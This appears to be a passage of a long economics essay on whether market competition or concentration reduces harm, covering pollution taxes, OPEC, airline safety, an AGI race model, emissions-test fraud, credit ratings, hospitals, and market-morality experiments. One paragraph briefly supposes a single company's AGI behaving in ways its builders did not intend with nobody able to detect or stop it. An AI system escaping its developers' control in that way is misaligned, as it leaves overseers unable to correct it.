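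If each unit does only 10 of harm, the ranking reverses. The best output is then 70, so competition causes a loss of 50 and monopoly a loss of 450. At 20 of harm per unit, the two losses are equal.

Buchanan's warning concerned taxes. The standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the harm, which raises the internalised share to 100 percent. With 30 of harm per unit, the tax cuts competing firms' output from 80 to 50 and removes the loss entirely. But the monopolist was already selling too little, and the tax cuts its output further, to 25, which raises the loss from 50 to 312.5. Choi and colleagues' formula sets liability below the full harm for a similar reason, since a firm already ignores part of what its customers gain.

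Most industries lie somewhere between these extremes. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) also considered industries with a few competing firms, and found that a tax may still help if market power is slight. The example gives the same result if each firm chooses its output assuming the others won't change theirs.

| Number of firms | Output, no tax | Loss, no tax | Output, tax of 30 | Loss, tax of 30 |
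|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 25 | 312.5 |
| 2 | 53 | 6 | 33 | 139 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 37.5 | 78 |
| 4 | 64 | 98 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 73 | 258 | 45 | 10 |
| Very many | 80 | 450 | 50 | 0 |

Without a tax, two firms come closest to the best output, but with the tax, more firms are always better. A government that can make firms pay for the harm they do therefore has much less reason to want a concentrated industry.

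### The oil cartel

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of states that hold back oil to keep its price high. Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, used cost and capacity records for nearly every oil field in the world to work out what a competitive market would have produced from 1970 to 2021. They estimate that market power, mostly OPEC's, kept about 68 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. They value the avoided damage at about $4 trillion, more than they estimate market power cost the world economy in other ways.

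The dollar figure is less certain than the tonnage. Asker and colleagues put the damage at $250 per tonne, but NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025), a summary of their work, puts it at about $60.

High prices also brought dirtier oil into use, because producers with dirtier fields sold more when OPEC held back its own oil. According to NBER, a Saudi barrel causes about 0.54 tonnes of emissions and an American barrel about 0.63. The dirtier oil cancelled only a small part of the benefit, because over 80 percent of the emissions come from using the oil, wherever it came from.

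The same thing could happen in AI. If a few careful developers raised their prices, some customers would move to cheaper models with weaker safeguards. The result could be worse than with oil, because a model without filters could do many times the harm of a model with them, while an American barrel is only about a sixth dirtier than a Saudi one.

### Selling less and taking more care

In these examples, market power reduces harm only by reducing sales, but a firm can also reduce harm by making its product safer. If twice as many people use a chatbot that is a third as likely to give dangerous advice, the total harm falls by a third. Selling less also does little to prevent a catastrophe that a single copy of a model could cause.

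A monopolist may choose too little safety or too much, even if only its customers are at risk. Spence (1975) explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*. If a firm charges everyone the same price, the most it can charge for an improvement depends on the customers closest to leaving, so the firm can't tell from that price how much its other customers value the improvement.

Suppose a developer sells a model to 100 hospitals and 100 small offices at one price. The hospitals would pay far more, but the offices are already paying the most they will. A new safeguard costs 3 per customer and is worth 10 to each hospital and 1 to each office, so its total benefit is 1,100 and its total cost is 600. The developer can raise its price by only 1 without losing the offices. It would collect 200 and spend 600, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the safeguard were worth 4 to each office and 1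 to each hospital, the developer would add it, even though its total benefit would be less than its cost.

The developer could avoid the first mistake by selling hospitals a safer version at a higher price, and if it didn't, a competitor might. But neither would have a reason to add safeguards that protect only outsiders.

A regulator would need to know how much the average customer values the safeguard, which is hard to find out. Spence suggested that limiting a monopolist's return on its capital may have advantages when quality can vary. Under a price cap, a firm can increase its profit by skimping on quality. If its permitted profit rises with the capital it invests, it has more reason to pay for improvements that need investment.

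### Whether profits pay for safety

Market power might also make products safer because care costs money, and a firm that barely breaks even may not have enough to spend on it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. The same year's margin would have been misleading because accidents themselves reduce profits.

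Rose controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

Some managers may be good at both making money and preventing accidents, which would link profits to safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with itself in more and less profitable years. The link became stronger, so differences between managers probably don't explain it.

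Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents at small airlines and no clear difference at the largest. Accidents are so rare, however, that Rose could not rule out an equal effect at all airlines. The contrast was sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where an extra percentage point was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents at small airlines but slightly more at the largest. These reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

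Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more closely. Her findings are not a case against competition. Accident risk did not rise after the US deregulated the industry in 1978, and she points out that judging deregulation would also require knowing how it affected profits.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving could decide whether they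 reach a target. If so, a profitable AI developer slightly short of the revenue it had promised investors might take more risks than one that had already missed its target by a wide margin.

A profitable firm can afford to be careful, but it may not want to be. Like Becker's prejudiced employers, the owner of an AI developer with little competition could afford to indulge an expensive preference, such as a wish to be remembered as the first person to build a superhuman machine.

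A richer firm, however, can pay for more of the harm it does. Suppose a disaster would do $250 billion of damage. If one of three developers with assets of $100 billion each caused it, that developer could pay for at most 40 percent of the damage. If the three merged, the new company could pay for all of it, and a court could make it take the whole loss into account.

### The same resources split among more firms

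In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, and spending more on speed improves its chance of being first. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

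A much simpler race with invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose a developer's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The chance that its system causes a catastrophe equals the fraction of its own resources that it spends on speed. Being first with a safe system is worth 100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every developer 100 billion. If there are *N* equal developers, each does best by spending this fraction on speed:

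(*N* − 1) / (3*N* − 1)

| Number of developers | Fraction spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | What each developer expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 billion |
| 6 | 29% | −18 billion |

A developer gains more from speed when it has more rivals. If one of two developers spends 1 percent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about half a percent, because it already accounts for half of the total spending. With six developers, the same increase raises its chance by more than 0.8 percent.

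With more than three developers, each expects to lose by racing but races anyway. In a race among four, a developer expects to lose 9 billion by racing but 27 billion by dropping out, because the other three would carry on. Tan's "suicide region" describes the same situation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race for a prize with negative expected value. The threshold of three depends on the invented prize and losses, so it is not an estimate for AI.

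Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it also makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but above that size it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limiting developers' access to computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as favouring a combination of policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

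Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only under some conditions. In the simple race, merging four developers into two reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 27 to 20 percent. The model leaves out what customers lose if the remaining developers raise their prices.

A new competitor can even make the race safer if it is cautious enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a public AI project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. A private developer might have a similar effect if it could convince its rivals that it had committed to going slowly, because in the model they would then slow down too.

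### Competition among frontier developers

Competition in frontier AI can be strong even though there are few developers. Two firms that sell nearly identical products can drive prices down to cost, and ten firms can all keep prices high if their customers cannot easily switch. The number of customers a developer would lose if it raised its prices or delayed its next model is a better measure of competition than the number of developers.

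Price cuts are also ambiguous evidence. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $2 per million words while the cost of running its model falls from $8 to $1. Customers pay 80 percent less, but the developer's margin rises from 20 to 50 percent. An observer would need to know developers' costs as well as their prices to tell whether competition has left them with less money for safety.

A developer may earn a healthy margin on each sale and still lose money. Suppose it takes in 10 billion a year and spends 5 billion on running its models and 8 billion on research and training. It keeps half of its revenue after running costs, yet loses 3 billion a year. It could become profitable by cutting research, but it might then fall behind. Safety may suffer at such a developer, as it apparently did at the smaller airlines Rose studied. The developer may also have the strongest reason to race,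 because it needs to win a large market to recover what it has spent.

Profits can also fund a race between developers. A merged developer that saves 2 billion a year by no longer duplicating work could spend the money on testing or on launching sooner. If a close rival remains, the merged developer has a strong reason to spend it on launching sooner.

The case for consolidation is therefore strongest when a merger leaves one developer far enough ahead to stop and fix a fault. A merger between two trailing firms would do much less for safety, since the leaders would be as close to each other as before.

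A government also has little control over foreign companies. Suppose three of the four developers in the simple race merge, and the fourth, in another country, stays independent with a quarter of the resources. The merged developer would then spend 15 percent of its resources on speed, and its rival 23 percent. The merger would still reduce the chance of catastrophe, from 27 to 18 percent. But this assumes that the foreign rival responds only to its chances of winning. If the rival's government saw the merger as a bid for military dominance and gave the rival more resources, the two developers could become equal in size, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 20 percent.

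Developers might get some of the benefit of a merger by agreeing to slow down while remaining separate companies. This would also preserve the variety that merging would eliminate, though antitrust law could prevent such an agreement.

### Relying on a few systems and a few firms

Suppose 100 million people use AI models, and each model has a 2 percent chance a year of developing a serious fault. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 2 percent chance each year that a fault affects all of them at once. If five unrelated models have 20 million users each, the expected number of people affected is the same, but the chance that all five develop a fault in the same year is about 3 in a billion. The chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent.

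The argument for fewer developers is much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. If a single faulty model could do irreversible harm to everyone, having one model is safer than having five. But when people can recover from a fault, they are safer with several models. If one stops working, a hospital can switch to another, and if one gives bad medical advice, a doctor may notice that the others disagree.

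Models from five developers may share the same faults. If they do, customers get little protection from being able to choose among them, while the developers still race each other.

A firm that everyone relies on is also hard to punish. If hospitals, banks and government offices all used one developer's model, a court might hesitate to award damages that would close the company, and the government might rescue it. A developer that expected a rescue would have a lower internalised share, even if it had enough assets to pay for the harm. That expectation could cancel the benefit of a merger that made the company richer.

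Regulators would also lose the information they get from comparing developers. With several developers, they can ask why one found a fault that another missed, or why one needs six months for a test that another finishes in two. If there were only one, regulators would depend largely on what it chose to show them, much as they once depended on the lead industry's own research.

A lack of competition could do the most harm if one company succeeded in building AGI and alone controlled it. That company might earn more by using AGI than by selling it, for example by taking over other industries one at a time. Customers could not turn to another supplier, and a government that relied on the company's systems might find it hard to regulate the company. If the AGI behaved in ways the company had not intended, nobody else would have a comparably capable system to help detect or stop it.

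## What happened in other industries when competition increased

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, competition at a fixed price makes firms give customers more of what they want, even if it harms other people. Car emissions inspections in New York State come close to a direct test of this, because drivers want to pass and other people breathe most of the exhaust. The state licenses private garages to do the inspections and sets the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less.

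### Garages that pass dirty cars

A garage that fails a car at inspection may lose the owner's repair work as well as future inspection fees. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that owners were 11 percent less likely to return the following year if their car had failed. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of that as gross profit.

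Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million computerised tests from 2007 to 2010, covering 11,423 garages. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) and allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Pass rates were about 0.09 percentage points higher for each extra rival. Since 7 percent of cars failed, this increase equals slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

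Garages in busy areas may differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for tests whose results should not depend on nearby competition. Organisations such as police forces, universities and utilities ran 442 garages that tested only their own vehicles. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, did not rise either.

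The garages probably cheated by erasing a car's fault codes, for example by disconnecting the battery, and testing the car before the warning light came back on. Erasing the codes also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Consistent with this, an extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had practically no effect for the newer ones.

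New garages helped to spread the harmful practice, whereas in Becker's theory new firms help to drive such practices out. An extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 points at an established garage and by 0.29 points at one in its first year. New garages could not offer a low introductory price, and 40 percent of them closed within a year. Yet a new garage with no rivals nearby was stricter than an established one.

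The state punished garages, but this evidently did not remove the incentive to cheat. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, with at least one at every garage, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years. They suggest that the added pollution equalled that of a million extra cars, but this assumes that the wrongly passed cars were among the dirtiest on the road.

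The main weakness is that garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove competition caused the difference. They also inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. Still, any other explanation would have to account for why rivals mattered only for cars that were easy to pass falsely and garages that could lose customers.

Carmakers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by the manufacturers themselves. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models on the market.

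### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. The paying customer therefore wants a high rating, while investors lose money if the rating is too high.

For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings*, studied what the two agencies did as a third, Fitch, grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries in which competition had increased by different amounts. In real estate, Fitch's average share rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006, while in air, sea and road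 transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had grown more. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time, the figure was about one in nine. The effect was larger for heavily indebted firms, which have more to gain from a good rating.

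Ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. The table shows how much more often firms defaulted within three years if S&P had rated them speculative rather than investment grade.

| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Speculative firms' risk of default, relative to investment-grade firms |
|---|---|
| 13% | 7.7 times |
| 31% | 2.2 times |

Becker and Milbourn's explanation, which follows Klein and Leffler, is that Fitch's growth reduced the future profits that had given the older agencies a reason to rate honestly. Those profits need to be unusually large in this market because agencies may first rate a bond 10 or even 20 years before it matures, so mistakes take a long time to show.

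Competition has had better results in some other markets for financial opinions. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that it had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can soon check their short-term forecasts. Becker and Milbourn also cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered a market with only one established agency, so adding a second agency may help even if adding a third does harm.

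The finding about Fitch is less secure than the one about garages. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. To address this, Becker and Milbourn predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its 1995 share, and found that ratings still rose with the predicted share. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's comparison also covers only 24 industries, and their test of default prediction uses only 186 defaults, so a few unusual industries could strongly affect the results.

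Ratings of government debt suggest that the effect depends on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that from 2000 to 2016 S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another competitor, DBRS, did. It also reports that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. These findings don't settle how competition affected ratings of the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, which Becker and Milbourn left out.

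### English hospitals when buyers bargained over price

Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) treat patients free of charge, but have twice had to compete for them. In the 1990s, local public agencies bought care for patients and negotiated price and quantity with hospitals. Doctors then referred patients to the available hospitals.

In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) measured hospital quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. Heart attacks are a useful test because patients need treatment at once, so a hospital has little chance to improve its figures by choosing healthier patients. The paper measured competition using the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive.

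A simple comparison of hospitals with many and few rivals would mostly compare cities with the countryside. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) made this kind of comparison for 1995 to 1998 and found only a small effect. The later study also used changes in government policy. Ministers introduced competition in 1991 and promoted it until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. If competition affected death rates, the difference in death rates between hospitals with many rivals and those with few should have changed as the policy did.

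Propper and colleagues found that competition between hospitals increased heart-attack deaths but shortened waiting times. The agencies that bought care knew each hospital's prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of its care. Hospitals apparently cut spending on care that nobody was measuring to improve their prices and waiting times.

This could happen even if every manager wants to save lives. Suppose a hospital charges £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,900, and better nursing would cost another £100 per patient. The hospital can pay for the nursing only by giving up its whole margin or raising its price to £5,100. If it raises the price, an agency that can't see the difference in death rates will send its patients to a rival that still charges £5,000.

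### English hospitals at fixed prices

In 2006 the government brought competition back under different rules. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, hospitals had to accept fixed prices, and every patient had to be offered a choice of five hospitals. The government also gave patients information on each hospital's quality and waiting times.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year, before and after the reform. The reform gave patients in large cities a real choice of hospital, but it did little for patients with only one hospital within reach. If competition helped, hospitals in large cities should therefore have improved more than hospitals with no rivals nearby.

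Gaynor and colleagues found that where competition was more feasible, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. This is the opposite of the result from the 1990s, although both studies covered the same country and Carol Propper worked on both.

The fixed price explains part of the difference. Suppose again that better nursing costs £100 per patient, and write *m* for the hospital's margin on each patient before it pays for the nursing. No rival can now undercut the hospital, so the nursing pays for itself if the number of patients rises by more than

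100 / (*m* − 100)

| Margin per patient at the fixed price | Rise in patients needed |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | 11% |
| £500 | 25% |
| £200 | 100% |
| £100 | No rise is enough |

A hospital with several rivals nearby can win more patients by improving its care, so improvement is more likely to be profitable. But it is profitable only if patients or their doctors notice the improvement and the government sets a high enough price for treatment. For example, a hospital with a margin of £100 per patient would lose money on an improvement that cost more than £100 per patient, however many patients came.

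The government changed prices, information and patients' choice at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also assumes that hospitals in both kinds of area would otherwise have followed the same trend. If city hospitals had adopted a new treatment earlier than rural ones, for example, their extra improvement would have looked like an effect of competition.

Heart-attack deaths, which studies of both periods used, are also an imperfect measure, because patients having a heart attack don't shop around and hospitals were therefore not competing for them directly. The measure makes sense if a hospital that improves its care to attract hip patients also gets better at emergencies, which is plausible but not certain. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's plans to extend competition.

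The two periods show that the number of hospitals is a poor predictor of competition's effects. A minister in 2005 who had read only the research on the 1990s would have expected more competition to increase deaths.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants in Los Angeles already competed, and inspectors already scored their hygiene, but customers rarely saw the scores. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards that showed a grade of A, B or C. This changed what customers could see but not how much competition there was, since the number of restaurants stayed much the same.

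In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied what happened after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. They found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue began to depend more on their hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the fall, so the restaurants must have improved their hygiene.

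In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed that the grade cards had caused the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent improvement in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

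The higher scores don't prove that hygiene improved, because an inspector who knows that a restaurant will lose customers over a B may round an 89 up to a 90. The evidence that grades changed what was profitable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made anyone healthier.

### When competition helped

In the table below, the customer is whoever decided which firm got the business.

| Market | Did the customer bear the harm? | Could the customer see the relevant quality? | Did firms compete on price? | Result |
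|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Very little | Yes, and preferred leniency | No | More competition, more false passes |
| Credit ratings | No, investors did | Yes, and preferred high ratings | Unclear | More competition, worse ratings (disputed) |
| Hospitals, 1990s | No, patients did | Waiting times, but hardly death rates | Yes | More competition, more deaths and shorter waits |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Yes | Partly | No | More competition, fewer deaths |
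| Restaurants with grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grades raised scores, effect on illness disputed |

Competition can be harmful even when prices are fixed. New York's garages and the reformed hospitals both had fixed prices, so they competed on quality, but drivers wanted to pass their emissions tests and patients wanted better care. But price competition isn't always harmful, since restaurants compete on price and still had a reason to earn an A for hygiene. Price competition seems to do the most damage when customers can easily compare prices and can't tell what a firm has left out to lower them.

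Better information also helps only if customers dislike the harm. If New York had publicly ranked garages by pass rate, many drivers would have used the ranking to find the most lenient one. The hospital reforms are therefore a poor guide to leaded petrol, which mostly harmed people other than the buyer.

Five cases cannot establish a general law, and none of them varied one condition while holding the others fixed. The studies of employers and airlines fit the pattern only loosely, because in those cases the harmful practice could cost the firm money directly. But Dewatripont and Tirole's model and Akerlof's account of hidden quality predict much the same pattern, which makes it more credible than the five cases alone would.

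### Which AI markets resemble them

Coding agents are probably closest to the reformed hospitals. Their buyers bear much of the harm, hear about some of the failures and can switch to another supplier, so competition should make the agents more reliable in ordinary use. But unlike the hospitals, AI developers also compete on price, and a buyer who can't compare rates of rare failures may choose the cheaper agent.

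Medical advice from a chatbot looks more like hospital care in the 1990s. Users notice whether an answer is quick, clear and friendly, much as the agencies noticed waiting times, but they often can't tell whether it is right. Free chatbots differ from the hospitals after 2006, even though their price is fixed at zero, because nobody gives users a reliable error rate for each chatbot.

Image generators resemble the garages because some users prefer the most lenient product and other people bear the harm. The evidence from the garages also suggests that new developers, who have few customers and may soon run out of money, will be the most willing to relax their filters. But a lenient garage can test only a limited number of cars, while a single image generator can serve every user who wants one without a filter. The lowest standard in the industry therefore matters more than the average.

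If AI developers choose and pay the firms that audit their systems, those firms will be in much the same position as credit rating agencies. A developer wants a clean report, and the people who rely on the report don't pay for it. An auditor with several competitors may worry that the developer will go elsewhere if the report is strict. The evidence on corporate ratings is disputed, but New York's garages had the same incentive.

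These comparisons work best for harms that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a hospital treats 500 heart-attack patients a year and 10 percent of them die on average. In about one year in 20, chance alone will move its death rate more than 2.6 percentage points above or below that average. A patient looking at a single year could easily mistake it for a hospital where 12 percent die. With ten years of records, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points, and the difference between the two hospitals becomes clear.

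There is no such record for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened. Every developer's count is zero, whether its systems are safe or very dangerous, and better data would come only after a catastrophe. Customers would have to judge developers by tests instead. Restaurant inspectors also have to judge kitchens without seeing anyone fall ill, since most dirty kitchens don't make anyone ill on the day of the visit, but they know from many past outbreaks that warm meat and unwashed hands are dangerous. Nobody can learn from past AI catastrophes which test results are worrying, so a developer could earn a top grade for precautions that have little to do with the danger.

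## What experiments with people and language models show

In studies of real industries, it is hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of whatever attracted the competitors. Garages choose where to open, and Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were rising anyway. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who faces a competitor. The groups then differ in other ways only by chance, so a large difference in their behaviour probably comes from the competition. Researchers can therefore test whether competition changes what people are willing to do, or only which people and firms stay in business. But they have to vary the competition and keep everything else the same, which did not happen in several well-known experiments.

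### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. If a participant turned down the money, the researchers bought the mouse and looked after it.

In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46 percent of participants who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Markets made little difference to choices with no moral side. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

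Breyer and Weimann (2013) replied in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way. It is hard to decide what counts as a market. A person who can take or leave €10 is in much the same position as a shopper looking at a price tag. Two people haggling over €20 have no competitors, and only the larger market had rival traders. The rise from 46 to 72 percent is therefore evidence about bargaining more than about competition.

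### The market or the repetition

The people who decided alone also made only one decision, whereas the pairs bargained over ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted a seller as willing to accept €10 if he accepted it in any round. Someone with a 20 percent chance of accepting in each round would have an 89 percent chance of accepting at least once in ten rounds.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied the market and the repetition separately. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The students clearly saw this as a moral question. When the researchers asked 62 others how most people would judge taking the money, 61 said most would call it inappropriate.

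The table shows how many participants were willing to take 10 francs or less at least once.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing without a market | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells reproduce Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But most of the increase between them comes from repetition, and the differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. Classifying the ten-round participants by their typical price instead of their lowest gives 57 percent with or without a market.

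Participants didn't become steadily less moral over the rounds. Among those who chose without a market for ten rounds, about 40 percent named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. The others changed their price between rounds. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treat a generous choice in one round as permission to take the money in another.

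The experiment had only about 100 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with a market raising willingness by up to about 14 percentage points for a single decision and up to about 17 for ten rounds. They are hard to reconcile with the 26-point rise that Falk and Szech found.

### Paying more to avoid harm

In both experiments, the only way to avoid the harm was to give up the money. Real buyers can often choose a more expensive product that does less harm. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied this choice in a laboratory market. Firms could make a cheap product that took money from a third party or one that cost more to make but did not, and consumers chose which to buy.

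Many firms and consumers in Switzerland avoided the harmful product, and consumers paid extra to do so. This generally continued when the researchers added more sellers or gave consumers less information. The result fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that stronger competition doesn't necessarily change how firms behave, at least when customers care about the harm. But consumers in these markets showed less concern for third parties than people who made a comparable choice alone. The Zurich students' choices about leprosy surgery therefore don't settle whether markets matter.

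When the same experiment was run in China, the harmless product had only 15 to 20 percent of the market, compared with about half in Switzerland, Björn Bartling said in an interview with the University of Zurich. He and his co-authors had expected a gap because China's market economy is younger and they thought the profit motive would be stronger there. But outside the market, Swiss and Chinese participants showed similar concern for others. They apparently differed in their view of how a buyer or seller may behave.

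Income may matter too. In another laboratory market, run by Bartling, Valero and Weber, consumers who were given higher incomes bought a larger share of socially responsible products. This supports Shleifer's assumption that people spend more on ethical conduct as they get richer. The experiment didn't test whether they would still do so when they can't tell which products cause harm.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

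To see how much results depend on study design, Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly chose 45 of the 95 proposals and divided 18,123 online participants among those 45.

Across all 45 experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If 41 percent of people would take the 10 francs without competition, an effect of this size would raise the figure to about 45 percent. A single experiment would need more than 4,000 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect, but each of the 45 had about 400.

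The effect also varied between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that this variation was about 1.6 times the typical statistical error of a single experiment. By a rough calculation, about three in ten equally reasonable designs would show that competition improved behaviour, even with unlimited participants. The result of any single experiment, including Falk and Szech's, may therefore reflect its design as much as the effect of competition.

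### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made a game out of the kind of race that theorists model. Two players, each representing a company, chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of money, worth £2, which was shared if the players tied.

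A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often. The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules, alongside what participants did from the second round on.

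| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, two players who always chose Unsafe would have done much worse than two who always chose Safe. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds would have carried only a 10 percent risk and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

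Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They later added the 10 percent version, and participants chose Unsafe more often in it. But the researchers recruited for the three versions at different times, so the groups differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. After adjusting for nationality and other differences, the researchers found no clear effect of the maximum risk.

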